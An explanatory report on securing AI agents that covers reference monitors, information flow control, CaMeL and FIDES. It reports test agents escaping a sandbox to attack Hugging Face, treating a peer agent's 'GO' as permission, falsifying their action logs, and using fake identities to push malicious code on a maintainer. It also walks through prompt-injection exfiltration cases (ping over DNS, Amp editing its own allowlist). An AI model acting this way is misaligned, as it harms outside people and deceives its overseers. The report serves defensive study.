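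METR used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier runs. Many sought both, which may explain why OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

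The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and some refused to take part. One agent stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which had no power to authorise this, then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

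### Which safeguards were off?

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the tests without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. It also left out the system prompts (standing instructions) that tell its commercial agents to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. Its monitors for agents' written reasoning were not running either. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with more safeguards.

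Conditions like these make the incident a poor guide to how often a commercial agent will overstep. OpenAI found that adding its production software and system prompt could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Instructions therefore help a great deal, even though the agents in the incident ignored one. If one agent in ten oversteps without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 1,000, and a company running 10,000 agents would still expect ten to overstep.

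OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they had an advantage they would not have against a new kind of failure.

### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem the same month. It was using 122 runs of seven models to compare two simulated networks on which agents practise cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations across ten of those runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

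AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The instructions didn't prohibit deceiving people or attacking systems on the real internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed, so the faulty prompt is only a partial explanation.

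In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was avoided only narrowly and through human vigilance. The maintainer did not work for AISI and had no part in the test.

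Agents overstepped in ten of 122 runs (about 8%), but the rate differed widely between models. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These numbers are small, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI also can't say how far the agents understood that their targets were real, and it found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The gym case, if true, is an example from ordinary use, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

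### Is the agent an insider threat?

Security teams already plan for insider threats, meaning harm from employees or contractors who have valid access. A company can limit what each person can reach, require a second person to approve large payments, and look for unusual activity. These precautions help with both theft and mistakes.

OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for the package server, and in May the agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Stricter identity checks would not have helped, because the agents were authorized to use the server.

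The insider-threat model fits worse once the agent reaches another organization's systems. Agents that were insiders at OpenAI intruded on Hugging Face's systems using other people's credentials. A company that plans only for insider threats may protect itself but overlook the harm its agent can do to others.

A larger difference is that the threat of dismissal or prosecution does not restrain an agent. The closest thing to a penalty in OpenAI's tests was failing the task. METR found that some agents accepted even this and ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, because the results might help the other agents.

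Many of the agents looked for ways to hide their cheating when they expected a scorer to catch it. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with their records. METR found that agents had falsified the record of an action in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, apparently only in small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may be about different logs, but either way, a company investigating an agent can't fully rely on records the agent can alter.

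OpenAI later locked the research model away, and a developer can retrain a model that misbehaves. These measures may prevent a repeat, but they don't give an agent that is already running a reason to hold back.

OpenAI's agents also rarely abandoned a task, even an impossible one, whereas an employee who has tried 50 ways into a system will probably give up and go home. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken. The shop can help by counting a complaint as finished when the agent refers it to a person. If the manager's target counts only closed complaints, the agent has no acceptable way to stop when it can't resolve one.

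### When copies fail together

The insider comparison also assumes that one employee's misconduct is largely independent of another's. Suppose the shop's refund service breaks down, and each of its 20 agents has a 1% chance of overstepping in response. If they act independently, the chance that five or more overstep is about one in 730,000. If they are copies of one model that all respond in the same way, the chance that all 20 overstep is one in 100. The average number that overstep is 0.2 in both cases, but a shop that plans for one rogue employee at a time is prepared only for the first case.

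Real agents fall between these extremes. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Nearly all the agents in the incident ran on the same model, which probably contributed. But they also had similar tasks and were reading one another's messages, and many of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never used the board. We therefore can't tell from the 90% figure how much of the agreement came from the shared model.

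Shared weaknesses can also affect the review of agents' behaviour. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description. The first reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no evidence that the reviewers were lying, but could not rule it out.

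If a shop uses another copy of its support agent to review refunds, the reviewer may share the first agent's weaknesses, though a different model might have different ones.

### A revised threat model for the support agent

OpenAI's technical report advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated cyber operation needs continuous human direction, or that limits on human attention and coordination will constrain it. It also says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever, as long as no single control has to be perfect. For the shop's support agent, the revised threat model might look like this.

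| | Outside attackers only | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| What the shop protects | Its money and its customers' records | Also the logs of what the agent did, and the people and systems outside the shop that the agent can reach, such as the courier's |
| Entry points | The mailbox and every tool that returns outside text | Also managers' instructions and targets, saved notes, messages from other agents, faulty or impossible tasks, and any credential the agent can find |
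| Possible causes of harm | A stranger or customer who writes hostile text, or an insider who alters the agent | Also a misread task, an authorised goal pursued by unauthorised means, another agent's message mistaken for permission, and one error repeated across many copies |
| Trusted components | The database software and the shop's own instructions | The permission checks in the database and refund service, and a log the agent cannot alter |

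The shop's instructions are no longer on the trusted list. The agent still learns from them what the shop wants, and they make harm less likely, but the shop can't rely on them to prevent it. The model, its explanations, its saved notes and any reviewer running on the same model are also off the list. Something outside the model therefore has to block anything the agent must never do.

Even the remaining components can fail. OpenAI relied on its package server to supply agents with software without giving them internet access, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in the server. If the shop's refund service has a similar flaw, a separate daily limit at the bank would still cap the loss.

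## Which access controls still work, and what must change in them?

A daily limit at the bank caps the shop's losses because the agent can't change or negotiate it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan, three universities and elsewhere, extends this idea to agents in general, arguing that a company should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce its security rules outside it. An operating system likewise confines a program without assuming it is harmless.

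The researchers accept that better-trained models reduce successful attacks, but they object to relying on the model alone, because it has to infer from ordinary language what it may do. A rule enforced outside the model applies whichever model the shop uses and whatever leads the agent to attempt something forbidden, whether a hostile letter, a misread task or a flaw in the model's training.

### One refund, checked outside the model

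A reference monitor is a component outside the agent that checks each requested action against a policy and allows or refuses it. Suppose the shop puts one between its support agent and the refund service. The customer with the broken kettle writes in, and the agent looks up the order.

1. The model names the refund tool and fills in the order number, £35 and the customer's card. So far it has only produced text.
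2. The scaffolding passes the request to the monitor. The agent can't go directly to the refund service, because only the monitor holds the credential for it.
3. The monitor establishes which agent is asking, and for which support ticket.
4. The monitor looks up the order itself and applies the shop's policy. The order must belong to the customer who opened the ticket, and the shop must not have refunded it already. The amount can't exceed what the customer paid, and the money must go back to the original card. Anything above £200 waits for a supervisor.
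5. If the request passes, the monitor sends it to the refund service and records the decision. If it fails, the monitor returns a refusal, and the agent has to handle the complaint differently or refer it to a person.

Now suppose the letter contains a prompt injection, and the agent asks to send £350 to a different card. The monitor refuses because the customer paid only £35 and the card doesn't match. The monitor never reads the letter, so the wording can't affect its decision, and the shop loses no money even though the attacker fooled the model.

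The monitor would also approve £35 for a customer whose kettle arrived in perfect condition, because it only guarantees that each refund stays within the policy.

Checking every request need not slow the agent much. Tallam tested a prototype of a policy engine's core and measured decision times of a few millionths of a second, though a check that has to look up an order would take longer. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the engine in Tallam's design can pause it, refer it to a person or change its details. For example, it could reduce a £40 refund request on a £35 order to £35.

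### Permissions for one task at a time

Least privilege still applies, but permissions should fit the task instead of the job role. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend setting privileges for each sub-task and revoking any extra rights as soon as the sub-task ends. For the kettle complaint, the agent could read that order, refund up to £35 and email that customer.

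Narrow permissions limit the damage even if the agent works very fast. The runaway agent in the earlier example could overwrite all 1,000 customers' delivery addresses in 200 seconds. If it had permission to change only the address on the current ticket, it could overwrite only one. The drawback is that someone has to decide the permissions for every ticket.

### How one permitted command defeated an approval rule

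For complete mediation, the agencies want systems to check identity and authorisation at every request instead of continuing to rely on a decision made at start-up. Checking every tool call is fairly easy, but a company also has to find every other way an agent can cause the same effect.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code that Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. Claude Code required approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it mistakenly allowed ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable, to run without approval.

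The attacker hid an instruction in a code file for the agent to read secret keys from a configuration file and then ping an address whose name contained them. Ping first has to look up a computer's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. That lookup carried the keys to a server the attacker controlled, so the ping itself didn't need to succeed.

Suppose 50 commands can send data out and all but one, ping, require approval. An attacker who knows about ping can still get data out. Requiring approval for ping would close that route, but another harmless-looking command may also be able to send data. A stronger rule would block all traffic to unapproved destinations, including DNS lookups, whichever command produced it.

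A network filter can detect where data is going but may not identify the data as a customer's address. The shop's policy is about customers and refunds, while the operating system handles files and connections. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the "semantic gap". To link the two levels, the paper proposes a system that would approve an action according to its purpose and then have the operating system check that the program did nothing more. The paper also points out that some current products check only the details passed to a tool, so a second program started by that tool can exceed what the check allowed.

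The agent must also be unable to edit the policy. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could change its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run without approval. A prompt injection could make Amp add an attacker's command to the list, and the command would then run without approval.

### Isolation from an agent that looks for a way out

Companies already run untrusted programs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network connections the programs can use. An agent may search for a way out, so every service it can reach from inside the sandbox has to withstand deliberate attack.

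OpenAI's sandbox failed this test in the Hugging Face incident, when the agents used the package server to reach the internet and exchange messages.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites Matthew Green's objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. The researchers reply that the incident shows incomplete isolation, not that isolation can't work. Their reply is reasonable, but an investigator can find an unguarded route after any escape, so it doesn't help a company predict whether its own sandbox will hold. Their advice to keep the trusted parts small and purpose-built is more useful. A server that could only hand out files from a fixed list would have given OpenAI's agents nowhere to leave messages and less to attack.

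The type of sandbox matters too. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a digest of more than 80 comments to NIST, reports that Cognition recommended virtual machines over containers. Each virtual machine has its own operating system core, while containers on the same computer share one, so a flaw in that shared core could let an agent out of its container and into the others.

### What should happen when a check fails?

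Under fail-safe defaults, the monitor should refuse a request even when it can't complete a check, for example because the order database is down. Refunds then stop until the database recovers, which is a tolerable delay for a £35 kettle. For an agent that disconnects infected computers, waiting for the check could do more harm than acting without it.

The agencies add that an agent should stop and consult a person when it is uncertain. But an agent may keep trying after a refusal, and at five attempts a second it could make 300 a minute. The agencies therefore recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The shop could suspend a ticket's permissions after a few refusals in a row.

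### Two approvers with different weaknesses

Separation of duties works because two people seldom make the same mistake or join the same fraud. The agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that both agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. This helps less if the approvers tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a support agent approves 2% of fraudulent refund claims, and a second agent must also approve each claim before it is paid. If the second agent is wrong equally often but independently, both approve only 0.04% of fraudulent claims, or one in 2,500. If the second is a copy that always repeats the first one's errors, 2% still get through. If it repeats half of them, 1% get through.

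The overlap for this hypothetical shop is assumed, but half is plausible. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful prompt injections against the same model, the attacks worked at least half the time.

An approver that runs on another company's model would probably share fewer of the first agent's errors. A determined attacker can still prepare for both models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attacks optimised separately for a model and its guard, when used together, got past both. The shop can also have the approver read the order record and the courier's delivery photograph instead of the first agent's summary, so that it can catch errors that don't show in the summary.

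The agencies also suggest dividing agents by role, so that one plans, another reads and a third acts. At the shop, the agent that reads letters would have no permission to pay refunds. A hostile letter could still mislead the reading agent, but to trigger a refund, the false information would also have to mislead the agent that pays.

### An identity for each agent

If the shop's 20 agents share one account, the shop can't cut one off without stopping them all. The agencies recommend a separate key for each agent and a registry of agents and keys. They also want services to refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry.

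They also call for credentials to expire when the job is complete. A fixed time limit protects less against an agent working at machine speed. A thief typing by hand can do little in five minutes, but an agent making five requests a second can make 1,500 in that time. A credential that works once, for one refund on one order, limits the damage however fast the agent works.

When agents delegate to one another, Tallam proposes that the policy engine record the whole chain of delegation and allow only the permissions that every party in it holds. Suppose the manager can read orders, track parcels, pay refunds and open payroll. The support agent can do the first three, and the sub-agent it creates can only read orders and track parcels. A request from the sub-agent carries only those two permissions, even though the sub-agent ultimately acts for the manager.

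Tallam argues that this prevents the confused deputy problem, but at a support desk it does so only partly. Customers can't pay themselves refunds, so if the shop put the customer in the chain, the agent couldn't pay one either. If the shop leaves the customer out, someone can still use a hostile letter to try to misuse the agent's permission to pay. The monitor therefore also has to check each refund against the order, as it did for the kettle.

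| Control | What carries over | What changes for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Grant only the permissions the work requires | Set them for each task and withdraw them when it ends |
| Complete mediation | Check every request | Check again at every call, cover indirect routes, and keep the policy out of the agent's reach |
| Isolation | Confine programs that nobody has verified | Treat every service the agent can reach as a possible way out |
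| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse unless a rule allows the action | Refuse when a check can't finish, and suspend an agent that keeps trying |
| Separation of duties | Require two approvers | Choose approvers with different weaknesses and different evidence |
| Individual identity | Give each principal its own account | Give each agent its own key and short-lived credentials, and record who delegated to it |

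### Eleven attacks, judged afterwards

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports its position with eleven real attacks on products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Devin and Cursor. For each attack, the researchers judged which of five principles the product had violated. Two of the principles are least privilege and complete mediation. Another, secure information flow, restricts where sensitive data may go. Tamper resistance requires that attackers can't alter trusted components, as they could with Amp's settings. The "human weak link" principle requires the design to allow for people who misread a prompt or set a policy wrongly.

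The researchers' summary table and written descriptions classify three of the attacks differently. These are the totals from each.

| Principle violated | Attacks, according to the summary table | Attacks, according to the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | 2 | 1 |

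In one attack on Devin, Cognition's coding agent, an instruction on a website made the agent start a web server containing all its files. Devin then used a testing tool to make the server public and sent the address to the attacker. The researchers count this as a failure of both least privilege, because the tool could expose anything on the machine, and information flow, because Devin accepted instructions from an unknown source.

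The researchers made these judgements in retrospect and did not test them by rebuilding the products with the missing controls and repeating the attacks. They also studied only attacks that had worked, so the counts don't measure how often following the principles prevents an attack.

Ten of the eleven attacks come from Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, which the paper also lists as an author affiliation. They are mostly what one skilled researcher found while looking for ways to steal data or take over agents through prompt injection, which probably helps explain why information flow appears in every case. In a sample of accidents such as the PocketOS deletion, least privilege would probably have ranked first.

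### Where does the policy come from?

The refund policy was easy to write because the shop knows what a proper refund looks like. Similarly, a phone app's developer can list the permissions the app needs because it does a fixed set of things. But an agent's user may describe a new task in one vague sentence, long after the developer has finished building the agent.

Suppose the manager writes, "Find out what happened to the Leeds parcel and put it right." The agent needs to read the order and the courier's tracking record. "Put it right" might mean a refund, a replacement or a claim against the courier. A policy that allows all three probably gives the agent more power than it needs, but one that allows only reading will prevent it from finishing the task.

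The agent then finds that the courier delivered the parcel to another customer with a similar address. To recover it, the agent needs that customer's phone number, which the policy doesn't cover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that outside content must not expand permissions by itself. If a courier's note could give the agent access to a second customer's record, an attacker could write a note to get that access. The manager could approve the extra access, or the shop could have a standing rule that an agent tracing a parcel may see the phone number of whoever received it.

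A language model could translate the manager's sentence into formal rules for the monitor. The researchers say that a correct translation would make the same decision as the original sentence in every situation the agent could reach. They identify three obstacles to guaranteeing this:

- A program needs testable definitions of words such as "sensitive" and "trusted", and the manager's sentence doesn't supply them.
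- Checking the rules against the sentence means interpreting the sentence, so the checker can also be wrong.
- The translator would need a known limit on how far its rules may depart from the request, and would have to update them as the task develops.

They write that existing systems typically leave the translation to a model and don't validate the result. They name several such systems but report no error rates for the resulting policies. Tallam's test version limited delegated permissions correctly in every trial, but the trials tested how well software enforces a policy, not whether the policy matches what the user wanted.

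An imperfect translation could still be useful. Suppose the shop's agents handle 600 tasks a day and attempt something harmful in one of every 200, or three times a day. If the generated policy is too permissive for 1% of tasks, and these errors are independent of the agents' errors, a harmful action gets through about once a month. The real rate would probably be higher, because a vague request can mislead both the translator and the agent.

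If the translator works before the agent reads any outside text, a hostile letter can't influence the policy. The shop can also read the policy and test it on old requests. If the shop removes a permission, the policy still refuses everything it refused before. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because fixing one behaviour may change another.

For common tasks, the shop could write the policies itself and have a model choose among them. A wrong choice would then grant only permissions that a person had reviewed, and unusual requests could go to the manager. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* proposes a similar combination of fixed enforcement and context-aware policies, because static rules often can't express whether an action is appropriate.

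### Adapt the old concepts or replace them?

In January 2026 NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters widely agreed that fundamental security principles remain relevant but need adapting. This is the commenters' view, not a finding by NIST. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, commenters most often said that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Several companies that commented also promoted their own technology as the basis for agent identity.

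The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners agree that agent security belongs within established frameworks, because AI systems are still IT systems and face many of the same threats. But they acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) go further in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, concluding that the field needs new concepts and engineering methods, "not merely an extension of existing ones". They report on a three-day workshop in Valencia, where 30 experts discussed future uses of agents and the problems these might cause. Like the comments to NIST, their conclusion is expert opinion.

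In one example, a user asks an agent to book a table. The agent gives the user's address to one restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent books somewhere else. The first restaurant keeps the address, even though the user won't be eating there. The user had agreed to a booking and the agent had permission to use the address, so an ordinary access check would find nothing wrong.

Existing principles can handle this case once somebody anticipates it. For example, a rule could apply least privilege to timing by withholding the address until a restaurant confirms the table.

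In another, harder example from Jenkins and colleagues, a pet-care assistant schedules deliveries, and the schedule reveals when the user's home is empty. Delivery times aren't on the usual lists of sensitive data, so a rule that protects only the listed items wouldn't cover them. They also ask whose consent matters when an agent affects a bystander, such as the person an agent reportedly removed from the gym's waiting list.

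The workshop participants did not agree on how much to replace. Much privacy research relies on contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting where a person first shared it. Some participants argued for discarding the theory because agents work across settings whose norms don't exist yet. Others thought the theory was sound but had to be applied differently.

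Jenkins and colleagues suggest practical controls similar to those proposed by the commenters to NIST, including fixed barriers around certain actions, and authentication instead of a simple yes-or-no prompt for sensitive decisions. They mainly ask what the rules should protect and who may set them, whereas the commenters mostly discuss how to enforce rules. Some commenters also want basic concepts revised. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that current definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

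They differ more over what organisations can safely do now. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and expanding their access gradually, which assumes that an organisation can tell which tasks those are. If Jenkins and colleagues are right that sensitivity often emerges from what an agent can infer, some tasks, such as pet-food deliveries, will look harmless until someone misuses the result. Existing concepts work well for unauthorised refunds, which the shop can define precisely, but it would find it much harder to define what its agent may infer from a customer's delivery times.

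## Can untrusted text be stopped from steering actions?

Training and detectors don't stop all hostile text, so some defences assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can do afterwards. The simplest is a rule David C cites, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Without such a limit, he warns, a prompt injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

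With the kettle letter in its input, the support agent could look up that customer's order and reply to them, but it couldn't open anyone else's record. Taken literally, the rule would also block the refund, so the shop has to allow refunds separately, under conditions that the reference monitor checks.

The rule is harder to apply when the agent reads text from several people. If it has read the letter, a courier's note and a supplier's invoice, it should keep only the powers that all three senders share. The shop then needs a reliable record of what the agent has read.

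### Two labels and a rule for combining them

Information flow control provides that record. It labels data by source and sensitivity, and restricts where the data may go and what it may influence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this decades-old method to AI agents in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft.

Each piece of data carries two labels. The trust label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be a simple "public" or "secret", or a list of the people who may read the data. Anything the agent produces takes the most restrictive label of its inputs:

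- If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted.
- Only people who may read every input may read the result.

Suppose only the shop and the kettle customer may read an order record, and only the shop and a supplier may read an invoice. If the agent reads both and then writes a note, only the shop may read the note.

The combining rule is deliberately cautious and assumes that every source influenced every word of the model's output. A language model mixes everything in its input, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes separating the influence of different sources as an open research challenge. Ordinary software keeps the labels, so a letter that claims to come from the shop's management is still labeled untrusted.

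### A refund and a message to a stranger

Security policies use the labels to restrict what the agent can do. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, say two policies are enough for most practical cases. Under the "trusted action" policy, a tool runs only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to use it. Under the "permitted flow" policy, a tool may send data out only if every recipient may read that data. A message needs to satisfy only one policy, so a manager can still have the agent send a confidential file to an outside accountant if the agent hasn't read anything untrusted first.

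Suppose the kettle letter also contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's order history to an outside address. Once the agent has read the letter and the order record, its context is untrusted, and only the shop and the customer may read what it writes. The agent proposes three actions.

| Proposed action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the customer about the order | Allowed | The customer may read everything the agent has read |
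| Send the order history to the outside address | Refused | The recipient may not read it, and an untrusted letter influenced the decision |
| Refund £35 | Held for a person | An untrusted letter influenced the decision |

The system stops the leak without having to recognise the hidden instruction. But it also holds up an honest customer's refund, and if it did that with every refund, the shop would again have so many approval requests that they wear reviewers out.

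The shop could write a looser policy for refunds that lets a letter prompt a refund but requires the amount and the card to come directly from the order record. The £35 refund would then go through.

As labels spread, they can also block harmless actions. If the agent opens a second customer's record in the same session, only the shop may read anything it writes from then on, so it can't reply to the kettle customer even if the reply doesn't mention the second customer. Starting a new session for each ticket would usually prevent this, but it wouldn't help with the missing Leeds parcel, where the agent needs both customers' details.

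FIDES slows the spread by keeping some text out of the model's context. It stores a letter under a name, such as "letter-1", and gives the model only the name. The agent can forward letter-1 to the warehouse without reading it, so its context stays trusted. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent, because the same steps work whatever the text contains.

Deciding whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement is data-dependent. FIDES can have a separate model with no tools read the letter and return an answer in a fixed form, such as "refund" or "replacement". The main model can also read the letter itself, but its context then becomes untrusted.

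### Planning before reading

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", makes the whole plan before any model reads outside text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) how CaMeL extends a two-model design he published in 2023.

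Suppose the shop's manager writes, "Send the customer in the latest complaint a copy of the receipt."

1. A privileged model sees the manager's request and the tool descriptions, but no letters. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program fetches the complaint, finds the order number and email address in it, fetches the receipt and sends it to that address.
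2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the complaint and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the complaint and returns the order number and the address. The program can require the answer to have a particular form, such as a valid email address.
4. The interpreter records that both values came from the complaint and are therefore untrusted. It also records who may read the receipt.
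5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks these records against the shop's policy. If the address belongs to the customer named on the receipt, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the manager.

A letter with instructions to export the whole customer list has no effect, because no line of the program exports the list. The letter could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's original design had no defence against this, and they added the check in step 5 to fix it.

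The program may contain alternatives, such as sending a receipt if the order exists and an apology if it doesn't. The letter can influence which one runs, but it can't add another.

The design can also improve privacy. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model running on the shop's own computer could do it. The company that supplies the privileged model would then never see the customers' letters.

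### How many tasks does CaMeL still complete?

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, claims that the system "effectively solves" this benchmark. Later tests mostly support the claim about attacks, but CaMeL left many ordinary tasks unfinished in those tests.

In *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), three models completed 59% to 79% of AgentDojo tasks without a defence and 33% to 52% with CaMeL. CaMeL reduced the average completion rate from about 72% to 41% and the attack success rate from 27% to zero. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL and also recorded no successful attacks in 629 attempts, but agents using it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present.

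Both papers present rival defences that beat CaMeL in their own comparisons, and neither team had much reason to tune CaMeL carefully. But the originators' results also show a loss in task completion, which Kolluri and colleagues, citing the CaMeL and FIDES papers, put at up to 30%.

Part of the loss comes from the policy checks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, using two models. CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with one model and 71% with the other when the checks were off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise figures, but the drop is large.

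Planning before reading reduces task completion even without those checks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) switched them off and tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which a lead agent passes parts of professional tasks to four specialist agents. CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that models that are better at programming cope better with planning before they read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shares an author with the original CaMeL paper.

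The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it hasn't seen. A company could write these descriptions once for each tool, and a test without them would understate how well CaMeL can perform.

Better descriptions can't help when the next step depends on something nobody could know beforehand. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark built around such tasks. In *EvoSafeHarness*, the three models completed 70% to 77% of AgentDyn's tasks without a defence and 0% with CaMeL. The shop would have the same problem with the Leeds parcel, since nobody could tell from the manager's request that another customer has it.

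Token use varies with the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The FIDES version used nearly 30 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

### Six restricted designs

A company may not need a general-purpose agent, and can then give up some flexibility to make its agent more resistant to attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

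| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that aren't on the list, and any response to a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading outside text | Changing the steps after reading |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no, for another step to combine | Comparing the documents' full text |
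| Dual LLM | One model plans using placeholders, and another without tools reads the text | Letting the planner read the text before choosing a step |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Steps the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Details of the message that the answer might need |

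The right choice depends on the job. For an assistant that manages its owner's email, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to reduce usefulness only slightly, because incoming mail should rarely determine which steps the assistant takes. At a support desk, however, the incoming mail is the request, so CaMeL has no trusted sentence from a manager to turn into a program.

The shop could write the programs itself, one each for broken goods, late parcels and questions about orders. A model would read each letter and choose which program to run. A hostile letter might cause the wrong program to run, but it couldn't create a new one. Letters that fit no program would go to a person. In a similar case study of a furniture retailer's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a fixed list of allowed requests will block some honest ones that the developers hadn't thought of.

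Context minimisation addresses a different attack, in which the user's own message contains the malicious instruction. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system first turns the question into a database search for current offers, then deletes the customer's message, so the instruction is gone by the time the model writes the quote.

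### Planning around the policy

An agent that doesn't know the policy may choose a forbidden route when a permitted one exists. For example, it might open a letter it only needed to forward, and then need approval for everything it does afterward. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES, to avoid this.

PRUDENTIA gives the model the policy for each tool and the labels on its context. Before opening hidden text, the model has to explain why it needs the text and list the actions it expects to take afterwards. It can then ask a person to endorse the text, which changes the label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential action, a person can endorse the email once instead of approving all ten actions separately.

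Kolluri and colleagues use two measures of how much an agent relies on people. The first, "human-in-the-loop load", is the total number of approvals the agent needs across the tasks it completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with no more than a given number of approvals. When that number is zero, the second measure is the share of tasks the agent can complete alone without breaking the policy.

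The table compares four agents on AgentDojo, all using OpenAI's o3-mini model, with results averaged over five runs. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential action, and the second asks only when its labels show that an action would break the policy.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
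| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

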